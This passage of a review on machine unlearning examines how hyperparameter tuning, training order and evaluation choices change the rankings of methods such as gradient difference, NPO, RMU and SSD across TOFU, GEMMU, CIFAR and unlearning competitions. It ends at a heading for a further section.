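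Lanyon and colleagues estimate that measuring UNSIR's accuracy on a forgotten class to within one point would take 184 trained models on average, with three runs each. Bad Teacher would need 12 models with four runs each. Few studies could train 184 models, but even a handful would be enough to tell whether a method's results vary by one point or by twenty.

### The order of earlier training

Two models can also differ because they learned the same material in a different order. Language models usually go through several rounds of training, for example on following instructions, then on specialist facts, then on safety. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama and Qwen models, with between one and 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, the TOFU authors, school mathematics and refusals of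 unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusals first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals, which served only as a convenient forget set.

The same method at the same learning rate gave very different results depending on when the model had learned refusals. After one pass of gradient ascent on the Llama model with eight billion parameters, the average log-probability of a refusal had fallen by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first, 7.2 if second, 8.2 if third and 2.9 if last. The side effects of gradient ascent also varied with the order. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by 24 points between orders on the largest Llama model and by 28 points on the largest Qwen model.

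Yu and colleagues call the slow forgetting of recent material a recency effect. They tested gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO, on all five models. Material learned last was forgotten most slowly in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model, which leaves two exceptions, though they report only one. Each result is a single number with no measure of spread, so some differences between orders may be ordinary variation between training runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the recency effect itself, because it appeared in all five models with gradient ascent, and this would happen only about once in a thousand times if the order made no difference.

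Training order also affected how deeply a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two differently worded answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, along with a refusal, and then had it unlearn one wording. Both wordings became much less likely in two of the six training orders, but only the targeted wording did in the other four.

They also prove that this kind of divergence can be unavoidable, using linear regression as a simple model. Gradient ascent on the squared error over $k$ forget-set examples, with inputs $X$ and targets $y$, changes the parameters by

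$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}(X\theta_{t-1} - y).$$

If two models go through the same steps, the targets cancel when one subtracts one equation from the other. The difference $\Delta_t$ between their parameters then follows

$$\Delta_t = \left(I_d + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)\Delta_{t-1},$$

where $I_d$ is the identity matrix. In every direction that the forget set covers, the difference grows by a constant factor at each step. A factor of 1.1 makes it almost seven times as large after 20 steps. The two models cannot both stay close to the same retrained reference, so no fixed number of steps is right for both.

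The proof covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone. Gradient difference also trains on a retain set, which could make the two models more similar again, and Yu and colleagues did not test such methods. In the methods they did test, the differences between training orders persisted across several learning rates and decay schedules.

The recency effect may matter for tuning on TOFU, where models learn about the invented authors in the last round of training before unlearning. TOFU doesn't match this experiment exactly, because the forget and retain authors appear together in that round. But if recent facts are harder to remove there too, a learning rate that suits TOFU could be too high for knowledge a model learned earlier.

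## What happens to rankings when every method is tuned

When results depend this much on settings, a ranking of methods depends on how well researchers tuned each one. New methods usually beat older baselines in the papers that introduce them, but the baselines may have run at poor settings. Three teams have tested this by tuning old and new methods and ranking them again. In all three comparisons, gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest methods, ranked at or near the top on forgetting and retention. When one team then added a privacy score, gradient difference fell to last place.

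### Comparing methods at equal retention

Two unlearned models are hard to compare when one has forgotten more and the other has retained more. Wang and colleagues deal with this by moving every unlearned model back towards the original until all of them retain about the same amount. They mix the parameters of the original model, $\theta_o$, with those of the unlearned model, $\theta_u$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

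A binary search then looks for the largest $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$\text{ES}_r(\theta_\alpha) > \tau\,\text{ES}_r(\theta_o),$$

where $\text{ES}_r$ is extraction strength on retained questions and $\tau$ is the share of the original score to preserve. The methods are ranked by the extraction strength of the mixed models on the forget set, where lower is better. Wang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and to 0.95 for Phi-1.5, a smaller model. The original Llama model scores 0.828 on the retained questions, so each mixed model should score above 0.745.

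They considered equalising retention by adjusting each method's settings instead, but results changed so abruptly with the settings that even intensive tuning often missed the desired level. Mixing changes the scores smoothly and needs no new unlearning run.

Mixing can reverse which method looks better. On TOFU's 200-question forget set, NPO left the Llama model with an extraction strength of 0.089 on the forget set and 0.499 on the retained questions. KL Min, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set, scored 0.000 and 0.199. After mixing, both scored 0.721 on the retained questions, and KL Min scored slightly lower on the forget set, 0.095 against 0.110. The ranking therefore applies only to methods followed by mixing. Mixing takes little compute, but a developer who uses KL Min without it gets a badly damaged model.

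### Older methods with a tuned retain weight

Wang and colleagues tried eight retain weights for gradient difference and eight for KL Min. For NPO they tried ten values of $\beta$ and then eight retain weights, and for RMU they tried 21 combinations of layer and steering coefficient. They kept each method's settings the same across all three forget set sizes, but RMU's settings varied by model. The table shows extraction strength on the forget set after mixing.

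| Method | Llama, 1% | Llama, 5% | Llama, 10% | Phi, 1% | Phi, 5% | Phi, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 | 0.597 | 0.562 | 0.530 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.133 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.249 |
| Gradient difference | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 | 0.345 | 0.414 | 0.494 |
| KL Min | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 | 0.212 | 0.377 | 0.491 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.239 | 0.550 | 0.740 | 0.600 | 0.452 | 0.550 |
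| NPO | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 | 0.126 | 0.377 | 0.350 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 | 0.468 | 0.425 | 0.521 |

On Llama, either gradient difference or KL Min ranks first for every forget set. Both had fewer trials than NPO and RMU, so a longer search can't explain their lead. On Phi-1.5, NPO does better than both methods on the smallest and largest forget sets and ties with KL Min on the middle one. Plain gradient ascent has the lowest Phi-1.5 scores on the two larger sets, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it overfits to the exact wording. On paraphrases of the 5% set, the model scored 0.235 after gradient ascent, almost the same as the 0.237 before unlearning.

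Much of the difference came from the retain weight. On Llama's 5% set, KL Min scored 0.690 with a retain weight of 1 and 0.095 with a weight of 10. If gradient difference, NPO and KL Min had all used a weight of 1, each would have scored above 0.43, and RMU, at 0.403, would have ranked first instead of fourth.

### How stable the order is

Some of the gaps in this table are too small to trust. The tuning results list one NPO configuration twice because it belongs to both stages of the search, and its two scores on Llama's 5% forget set are 0.497 and 0.606. If the two runs differed only by chance, the 0.015 gap between KL Min and NPO on that set means very little.

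Gradient difference also changes rank when its retain weight moves by one step. On the 10% set, weights of 1, 2 and 4 give scores of 0.293, 0.098 and 0.318. Wang and colleagues chose 2, which puts the method first on that set, but its scores at the weights on either side are much worse. With a weight of 4, it would come second on the 10% set but rise from third to first on the 5% set, with a score of 0.090.

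Mixing doesn't make retention exactly equal. KL Min and NPO ended at 0.721 on Llama's 5% set, below the required 0.745, and gradient ascent ended at 0.702 on the 10% set. The published search procedure returns the last mixture it tested, even if that mixture failed the requirement, which would explain the shortfall.

The required level of retention can also affect the ranking. Wang and colleagues repeated the 5% comparison with $\tau$ at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and concluded that the ranking by forgetting stayed the same, but their figures only partly support this. On Llama, KL Min comes first or ties for first at every level, but gradient ascent falls from third place at 0.4 to last at 0.9, while NPO rises from fourth to second. At 0.4, NPO retains 0.538, well above the required 0.331, because even the unmixed model has done little enough damage to pass. The ranking does not take into account that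 NPO retains more than the other methods.

Finally, the main comparison tuned only some of the settings. On each model, all methods shared one learning rate and ran for five epochs. Wang and colleagues later varied both settings, but only for KL Min. On Llama's 5% set, KL Min's score worsened from 0.095 to 0.539 with a learning rate ten times higher, and to 0.406 with one ten times lower. The shared rate therefore happened to suit KL Min, but it may not have suited the other methods. Stopping after three epochs instead of five improved KL Min's score to 0.005, and the other methods might also have gained from stopping at a different point.

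Dorna and colleagues object that this whole framework depends on extraction strength. The same measure is used to set the mixture, choose the settings and report the result. It doesn't measure privacy, so it can't penalise a model for forgetting too much, and it doesn't measure whether the model still writes fluently about the forgotten subject. The 0.005 from stopping early therefore counts as an improvement, whether or not a retrained reference model would score that low.

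### Two rankings of the same eight models

Dorna and colleagues used more measures in their own comparison. They ran eight methods on TOFU's 400-question forget set with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Besides gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, these were:

- IdkNLL and IdkDPO, which train the model to answer "I don't know" in two different ways,
- AltPO, which trains it to give plausible alternative answers,
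- UNDIAL, which trains it to imitate its own predictions with less confidence in the forgotten answers.

They state that each method had 27 tuning trials, but the ranges they list give 20 combinations for gradient difference and IdkNLL, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for the others. The extra trials would give little advantage by chance, since among equally good configurations the best score of 27 would exceed the best of 20 by only about 0.13 standard deviations on average.

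Each configuration was chosen by the harmonic mean of its memorisation and utility scores, without the privacy score. The privacy score compares how well four membership attacks work on the unlearned model and on the reference model, and a score of 1 means they work equally well on both. The table ranks the chosen models with and without the privacy score. A higher forgetting score means the model retains less.

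| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Mean without privacy (rank) | Mean with privacy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 (1) | 0.009 (8) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 (2) | 0.15 (joint 4) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.71 (3) | 0.14 (7) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 (4) | 0.15 (joint 4) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 (5) | 0.52 (2) |
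| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 (6) | 0.53 (1) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 (7) | 0.42 (3) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.14 (8) | 0.15 (joint 4) |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Dorna and colleagues report 0.58 for the reference in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47. Gradient difference ranks above the reference with either value.

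### Why luck can't explain the reversal

Both rankings use the same measurements of the same eight models. Gradient difference moved from first to last only because the formula changed, not because of differences between runs.

The effect of luck in choosing the best configuration is also far too small to explain why gradient difference ranked first. It scored 0.97 on forgetting, while the reference scored 0.31. This gap is many times the sampling error on 400 questions, so gradient difference would almost certainly score far above the reference on a new set of questions about the same authors.

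The cause is a mismatch between the selection score and the goal of matching a retrained model. The score keeps rising as forgetting approaches 1, although the ideal model has a forgetting score of only 0.31. Among models that keep full utility, the search will therefore favor one that has forgotten too much. Adding questions or seeds would make the choice more reliable but not better. Adding trials could even make the result worse, because a longer search is more likely to find a configuration that forgets more.

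Gradient difference's last place is therefore also a result for one configuration. The search may have passed over gentler configurations with better privacy because their selection scores were lower. SimNPO may have benefited from the limits of its search range. Its chosen model had almost the same forgetting score as the reference, even though more forgetting would have raised its selection score. If the range had included a configuration that forgot more without losing utility, the search would have selected it, and SimNPO might have had worse privacy.

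The size of the drop depends partly on the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average of the three scores, SimNPO would still come first, at 0.65, but gradient difference would come second, at 0.59. SimNPO's lead over RMU under the harmonic mean is only 0.01, and Dorna and colleagues give no measure of spread, so the two are best treated as tied. In their slides on the work, they name SimNPO as the best method but add that the ranking varies greatly with experimental design, including tuning.

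### GEMMU and its held-out images

Chew and colleagues built GEMMU to test whether a multimodal model has forgotten a subject or only the pictures used in unlearning. The benchmark covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models already knew. For each subject, the unlearning methods train on five images, and the test uses ten others with reworded questions. Half of the tests show an image and ask about its subject, and the other half name the subject in text.

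Chew and colleagues plot an example in which the model seemed to have forgotten more and retained more on the training examples than on the new ones. Scores on training examples can therefore overstate both forgetting and retention. They also found a larger gap between training and test results for questions with images than for text-only questions.

Chew and colleagues chose settings using only the five training images, which may have led to worse choices, since a configuration that overfits to those images looks better than it is. They considered five images too few to set some aside for validation, but recommend doing so in benchmarks with more images.

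The comparison covers nine methods on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It ranks the methods by their average score on retained subjects minus their average score on forgotten ones. The figures below are calculated with this formula from the published test results.

| Method | LLaVA score (rank) | Qwen score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 60.9 (1) | 53.6 (2) |
| SCRUB | 31.1 (4) | 59.0 (1) |
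| Training on "I don't know" (IDK) | 34.4 (2) | 31.4 (3) |
| KL Min | 34.0 (3) | 0.6 (7) |
| RMU | 17.9 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| MANU | 4.2 (6) | 21.6 (5) |
| LLMU | 1.6 (7) | 1.2 (6) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 (8) | −0.6 (8) |
| NPO | −0.1 (9) | −1.2 (9) |

MANU removes selected neurons, and LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers. Averaged over both models, gradient difference (2022) and SCRUB (2023) score highest, with about 57 and 45 points, and IDK is third with 33. MANU (2025) had outperformed gradient difference on an earlier benchmark, MLLMU-Bench. Tuning alone may not explain the reversal, because GEMMU also uses real subjects instead of invented ones and tests on new images.

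No method removed the targeted knowledge without harming performance on what the model was meant to retain. Gradient difference removed nearly all the targeted knowledge from LLaVA, but it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images of retained subjects from 72.3% to 48.5%. SCRUB did less damage but left much of the targeted knowledge accessible through text.

### A learning rate can reverse a comparison

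GEMMU shows how a shared setting can determine which method wins. When Chew and colleagues ran KL Min and RMU on LLaVA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL Min won by a wide margin. The search later selected $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both methods, and KL Min ranked two places above RMU.

IDK shows the same sensitivity within a single method. On the fruit images, with Qwen, three of its four learning rates left accuracy on the forgotten fruits almost unchanged after eight epochs, and only the highest, $2 \times 10^{-4}$, worked. If the range had stopped at $10^{-4}$, a researcher would have concluded that the method failed on this task.

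Across all methods, many configurations reduced the knowledge the model was meant to keep as much as the knowledge it was meant to forget. Comparing methods at arbitrary settings would mostly have shown how much each one damaged the model in general.

### When the best setting lies at the edge of the range

Most of GEMMU's chosen learning rates are at the top of the range searched. This is true of gradient difference, KL Min, IDK, SCRUB and RMU on both models, so some of the ranks are uncertain.

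KL Min's seventh place on Qwen is the most suspicious ranking. The highest learning rate tried there was $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and even at that rate the method lowered scores on the forgotten subjects by only about 3%. On LLaVA, where the range went up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, it came third. The two models may need different rates, so a higher rate might not have helped on Qwen, but the ranking there is only weak evidence against the method.

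The order at the top is uncertain for a similar reason. On Qwen, gradient difference used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the highest one tried, and finished 5.3 points behind SCRUB. On LLaVA, the search for gradient difference covered rates up to five times that value and again chose the highest.

The obvious remedy would be to search a wider range of settings. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) starts from each method's published settings and extends the range in both directions until some runs barely change the model and others reach the target level of forgetting. It then adds intermediate values wherever a small change in a setting causes a sharp change in the result. A search like this would have shown whether KL Min could work on Qwen.

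GEMMU's search also varied one setting at a time. Chew and colleagues compared values of RMU's steering coefficient at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but the search over learning rates then chose $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The best coefficient may be different at the higher rate. SCRUB has the same problem, because its forget weight was chosen at a learning rate that differed tenfold from the final one. For NPO, the search tested six of the 12 configurations in a full grid.

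### What the GEMMU score rewards

Each result comes from a single random seed. On LLaVA, gradient difference's 26-point lead would probably hold with other seeds, but the 0.4-point gap between IDK and KL Min might not. The 0.1-point gap between IDK and RMU on Qwen is also too small to rely on.

Some methods also gain points by learning about the retained subjects, which may be useful but isn't unlearning. IDK raised LLaVA's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about images of retained subjects from 40.4% to 87.8%. If each retained score were capped at the original model's level, gradient difference would still lead on LLaVA and SCRUB on Qwen, but IDK would fall from second to fourth on LLaVA and from third to fourth on Qwen.

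The average over images and text also hides that RMU affected image questions far more than text questions. It cut Qwen's multiple-choice accuracy on images of forgotten subjects from 88.8% to 2.5%, but accuracy on the text questions fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model could no longer recognise the subjects in images, but it could still answer most text questions about them. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to stop a model from identifying people in photographs. On the image questions alone, RMU would come second on Qwen with 62.9 points, close to SCRUB's 66.5 and ahead of gradient difference's 51.4.

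### What equal tuning repairs and what it leaves open

Three methods appear in all three studies. The table gives their ranks after tuning, using the 10% forget set for both TOFU studies.

| Comparison | Number of methods | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Dorna and colleagues, without privacy | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Dorna and colleagues, with privacy | 8 | 8 | joint 4 | 2 |
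| Chew and colleagues, LLaVA | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Chew and colleagues, Qwen | 9 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Tuning the baselines removes one common source of error, which is that a baseline can perform poorly because it was run at unsuitable settings. The good results for gradient difference are fairly convincing because they come from different models, data and measures of retention. Beating gradient difference at only one retain weight and one learning rate does not show that a new method forgets more for the same damage.

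The privacy result limits that conclusion, because gradient difference does well only in rankings that score a model higher the more it forgets. Those rankings are relevant to removing hazardous knowledge, where a developer may not mind removing too much, but much less relevant to a privacy request. Tuning every method equally on the wrong score moves them all towards the wrong result, especially the methods that can forget most.

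An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee an equal chance of finding good settings either. Four learning rates may be enough for a method that works across a wide range but too few for one like IDK, which worked at only one of the four. Researchers also have to decide which version of a method to tune. Wang and colleagues and Dorna and colleagues both add a retain term to NPO, while Chew and colleagues describe it without one and list no retain weight among its settings. In their LLaVA results, NPO scored an average of 44.1 on forgotten subjects and 44.0 on retained ones, as one might expect from a method without a retain term. Its last place in GEMMU is therefore weak evidence about the version that the other two studies tested.

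*Forget What Comes Next* reports each method's Pareto frontier instead of a single configuration. The frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on both forgetting and retention. Readers can then decide for themselves how much damage is acceptable, although the frontier still depends on how forgetting and retention are measured.

Tuned settings may suit only the data used to find them. Wang et al. and Dorna et al. ranked the methods on the same TOFU authors they used for tuning. GEMMU tests the methods on new images and questions, but these cover the same subjects used for tuning. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead tunes each method on one random forget set and averages the results over three other random sets of the same size. With three trained models and three repeats, that makes 27 runs per method.

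## Whether tuned settings work on new data, models and requests

The most direct way to find out how much tuning inflates a method's results is to choose its settings on one dataset, model or forget set and score it on another. A poor score on the new task may mean that the settings do not suit that task, or that the method fails there whatever its settings. Retuning on the new task helps to distinguish these causes.

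### SSD's threshold on three image datasets

Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, ran such a test on SSD, the method that shrinks parameters whose importance to the forget set exceeds a threshold. They compared it with LFSSD, a version that needs no labels, and with their own method, UnAct. UnAct weakens a fixed share of the units in a network's late layers, choosing those that respond most strongly to the images it should forget. The task was to make an image classifier forget one class. They measured the distance from a retrained model as

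$$\Delta = \left|A_r - A_r^{\text{retrained}}\right| + \left|A_f - A_f^{\text{retrained}}\right|,$$

where $A_r$ and $A_f$ are test accuracy on the retained classes and on the forgotten class, in percentage points. A perfect match scores 0. The original CIFAR-10 model, before any unlearning, scores 93.72.

SSD's best threshold was 8 on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-20 and 50 on CIFAR-100. For each dataset, the table gives $\Delta$ for the best settings on that dataset and for the settings that did best on average on the other two datasets.

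| Method | Source of the settings | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Same dataset | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| SSD | Other two datasets | 31.23 | 0.54 | 32.42 |
| LFSSD | Same dataset | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| LFSSD | Other two datasets | 93.72 | 0.45 | 20.58 |
| UnAct | Same dataset | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| UnAct | Other two datasets | 1.37 | 0.82 | 3.46 |

On CIFAR-10, LFSSD with borrowed settings scored the same as the original model, so it had apparently forgotten nothing. The range of good settings there is narrow. With importance averaged over batches of 256 images, increasing SSD's threshold from 8 to 10 raises $\Delta$ from 0.29 to 93.49. Keeping the threshold at 8 but using batches of 64 raises $\Delta$ to 31.23.

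Muizz and colleagues explain that an importance ratio doesn't mean the same thing on every model. UnAct fixes in advance the share of units to weaken, so the size of its change carries over better from one model to another. Its best settings still differed between datasets, with 20 rounds of weakening on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20 but only one on CIFAR-100.

Muizz and colleagues designed one of the three methods. They used a single random seed, but gaps of 20 to 90 points are too large to be due to chance. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with broader labels, so two of the three datasets contain the same images, but SSD's and LFSSD's settings still failed to transfer to CIFAR-100.

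The rows with settings from the same dataset have a different weakness, because Muizz and colleagues chose those settings on the same test images used for the reported results. They also tried a second rule that needs no retrained model. Among the configurations with zero accuracy on the forgotten class, it picks the one with the highest retained accuracy. It chose the same configuration as the first rule in eight of nine cases, and in the ninth its choice was only 0.03 points worse. However, they acknowledge that this rule only removes the need for retraining, and that the settings are still not chosen on held-out data because it uses the same test images.

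Settings transferred well to new classes within a dataset. Muizz and colleagues kept three classes out of tuning: babies and lamps in CIFAR-100, and household electrical devices in CIFAR-20. With settings chosen on other classes, all three methods came within 1.25 points of the retrained model, and retuning on the new class would have gained at most 0.51 points.

The results were less reassuring on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. Muizz and colleagues chose UnAct's settings for this network using one CIFAR-10 class. By their averages, $\Delta$ was about 3 on that class and 13.60 on the other four. Part of the gap may arise because that class was easier to forget. SSD, whose settings were chosen using all five classes, also did better on it (25.8 against 35.7).

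### Telling bad settings from a bad method

Suppose that configuration $c_A$ did best on task $A$ and $c_B$ did best on task $B$. The loss from taking $c_A$ to task $B$ then has two parts:

$$\Delta_B(c_A) - \Delta_A(c_A) = \underbrace{\left[\Delta_B(c_B) - \Delta_A(c_A)\right]}_{\text{harder task}} + \underbrace{\left[\Delta_B(c_A) - \Delta_B(c_B)\right]}_{\text{unsuitable settings}}.$$

In one experiment, Muizz and colleagues tuned SSD with every training image of the forgotten class, then gave it only some of those images. They ran it with both the original threshold and the best threshold for each number of images.

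| Dataset and number of images | $\Delta$, old threshold | $\Delta$, new threshold | Loss from harder task | Loss from unsuitable settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 89.85 | 87.47 | 87.18 | 2.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 51.39 | 8.91 | 8.62 | 42.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 25.12 | 23.03 | 22.74 | 2.09 |
| CIFAR-20, 5 | 72.95 | 64.62 | 64.36 | 8.33 |
| CIFAR-20, 500 | 18.02 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 16.19 |
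| CIFAR-20, 1,000 | 13.61 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 12.89 |

With 500 images, most of the loss came from the old threshold. With five images, SSD did badly at every threshold tried, so it seems to need more images. The CIFAR-10 result for 1,000 images is odd, because retuning should help there at least as much as it did with 500. Another setting may also have needed to change. Muizz and colleagues varied only the threshold, between 5 and 50, so a wider search might show that some of the loss in the "harder task" column was due to tuning. They also chose the new thresholds on the test images, which makes retuning look slightly better than it is.

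Some published failures of unlearning methods were caused by their settings. The paper that introduced SSD reported that the method failed on the three CIFAR-100 classes that Muizz and colleagues kept out of their tuning. With SSD's default threshold of 10 and batches of 256 images, forgetting the "baby" class cut accuracy on the remaining classes to 6.1%. With settings tuned on classes other than those three, accuracy on the remaining classes was 77.3%, compared with 77.8% for the retrained model.

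The cause is less clear for repeated requests. Muizz and colleagues asked each method to forget five classes one after another without retuning. On CIFAR-10, the model still recognised 76.1% of test images from the five classes after SSD, and 0.3% after UnAct. The SSD figure is about what one would expect if SSD had left four of the five classes untouched. A new threshold for each request might have fixed this, but they did not try one. On CIFAR-100, both methods forgot the classes, but accuracy on the other classes was lower with UnAct (70.8%) than with SSD (77.1%).

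### A two-phase test in continual learning

The fullest experiment of this kind comes from continual learning, which trains a model on a series of tasks while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. Researchers there usually choose settings on one series of tasks and report results on the same series. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, used two phases instead:

1. Draw 30 random configurations of each method.
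2. Run each configuration on five random orderings of the classes in one dataset, and keep the one with the best average.
3. Run that configuration, unchanged, on five orderings of classes from different data, with the same number of tasks and of classes per task.

One of these tests used 100 classes of ImageNet photographs for tuning and 100 other classes for evaluation, with ten new classes per task. The table shows accuracy averaged over the ten stages.

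| Method | Year | Tuning classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiC | 2019 | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| WA | 2020 | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| PODNet | 2020 | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| DER | 2021 | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| FOSTER | 2022 | 72.0% | 68.4% |
| MEMO | 2022 | 71.3% | 71.4% |

Most scores rose on the new classes, which seem to have been easier, so the gaps between methods are more informative than the scores themselves. On the tuning classes, FOSTER trailed DER by 0.9 points and MEMO trailed it by 1.7. On the new classes the gaps were 8.7 and 5.8 points, and both methods fell below three older ones, though MEMO only narrowly. Given how much FOSTER's results varied between orderings, luck in choosing among 30 equally good configurations would add about 0.9 points to its tuning score, which is too little to explain how much further it fell behind DER.

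The result depends on the measure. Judged only by accuracy after the last task, FOSTER and MEMO were already about five points behind DER in the tuning phase. They were eight to nine points behind on the new classes but still beat the three older methods there. Another recent method, BEEF, did about as well as DER on new classes in a six-task version of the test, although numerical errors stopped some of its ten-task runs.

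These comparisons don't show how FOSTER would have done if retuned on the new classes. Cha and Cho's experiments with pretrained models come closer to showing this, because they evaluate methods on the same data with settings from two different sources. EASE, a recent method, averaged 81.7% on held-out classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions, when tuned on other ImageNet-R classes. Ranpac, its main rival, did equally well. When tuned on photographs of birds, EASE fell to 73.6% and Ranpac to 79.8%. EASE's eight-point drop came from the settings, since the evaluation data was the same.

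Similarity between the two datasets therefore mattered for EASE, but it was not enough for FOSTER, whose two sets of classes both came from ImageNet.

### How much of this applies to unlearning

Unlearning shares the features that probably caused these losses. Its methods balance two opposed goals and add their own settings, and researchers often report results on the same data they used for tuning. Bad settings may also do more harm in unlearning. In Cha and Cho's experiments, they typically lowered accuracy by a few points, while the borrowed settings for SSD and LFSSD mostly failed to remove the class or damaged the model.

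But a continual-learning system has to fix its settings before the later tasks arrive, whereas a developer with an unlearning request already has the forget set and can tune on it. Cha and Cho's result is therefore a reason to be cautious about copying settings from a paper, and about rankings that assume readers will do so. It doesn't show that a method fails when the developer repeats the search for every request. Naderloui and colleagues assumed that a provider can adapt the settings to each forget set, but noted that this might be hard in practice.

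No unlearning study appears to have repeated the full design of tuning many methods on one dataset and ranking them on another, but several have done part of it. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) splits TOFU's evaluation data, using 15% to choose settings and 85% for the final test. This protects against settings that happen to suit particular questions, but both parts concern the same unlearning request. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) searches the same grid of settings across different datasets, networks and kinds of deletion, chooses settings separately for each run, and counts how often each value is best. These counts show whether the best settings stay the same, but not how much worse the results would be if a user reused settings from another run.

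Other evidence suggests that reusing tuned settings can make results much worse. Alon and Dar retuned every method for their networks because settings meant for networks of other widths can severely degrade the results. The clearest example for language models is JensUn, whose settings for one TOFU forget set failed on another, though this was tested only in single runs.

### Competitions with hidden data

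Competitions can keep tuning and testing separate because the organisers run the final test. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues organised one for language models, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025). They trained two models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, to memorise short stories, invented biographies containing personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Entrants received the models and some of the documents, divided into forget and retain sets, with a suggested 80:20 split for tuning their settings. They then submitted code, which the organisers ran on private forget and retain sets.

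The entrants' code therefore had to work on an unseen request, but the request was very similar to the public data and concerned the same models. The organisers also accepted up to five programs per team and put the best on the leaderboard. If a team's five programs were equally good, reporting only the best score would raise the team's result by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. The winner's lead on the larger model, 0.706 to 0.487, is probably far too big for this to matter.

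Ramakrishna and colleagues also ran four standard unlearning methods with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs (ten) on both models, which had been trained on the same documents. With these settings, the larger model forgot too much and the smaller one too little.

Team SHA256 had a similar problem with its choice of which layers to train. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports that the team took second place on the smaller model with this choice, but that it also cut the larger model's MMLU accuracy from 50.9% to 27.5%. The choice seems not to have transferred to the larger model, but the smaller model started at only 27% on MMLU, close to random guessing, so similar damage to it would have been hard to see. The entry's final score of 0.711 on the larger model would have won if the organisers had not required a minimum MMLU accuracy.

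Testing on hidden data doesn't make up for a poor measure. ZJUKLAB, the team that placed second on the larger model, combined two models unlearned with different settings. The combined model scored 0.944 for removing the documents but only 0.048 for privacy. The privacy score is $1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$, where AUC measures how well an attack separates forgotten documents from ones the model never saw. An AUC of 0.024 and one of 0.976 both give 0.048, so the score doesn't show whether the model forgot too much or too little. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that this score and measures of text overlap are not enough to judge unlearning.

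An earlier competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, drew 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions. Entrants had to remove some people's photographs from a model that estimates age from faces, in no more than about a fifth of the time needed for retraining. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give the scoring formula as

$$\text{score} = \mathcal{F} \times \frac{A_{\text{retain}}^{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{retain}}^{\text{retrained}}} \times \frac{A_{\text{test}}^{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{test}}^{\text{retrained}}}.$$

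The forgetting term $\mathcal{F}$ is computed from many unlearned and retrained models, each trained with a different seed. For every forgotten photograph, the organisers try a range of simple attacks to tell the two groups of models apart, and keep the result of the strongest. An entry therefore loses points for forgetting too much as well as too little, and it can't win by working well on only one trained model.

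The best entries beat existing methods on this score, and their ranking stayed stable when the organisers varied the evaluation. But the organisers defined success using one dataset and one forget set, so the ranking applies to a single request. Triantafillou and colleagues also examined how the algorithms generalise to other datasets, and found strengths and weaknesses that a single leaderboard would not show.

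Readers also can't tell from a leaderboard position how far an entry's score fell between the team's own tests and the final one. The organisers would need to publish both scores for the same program, using the same measures. SemEval's division into public and private documents would make this comparison easy.

### Benchmarks altered after the fact

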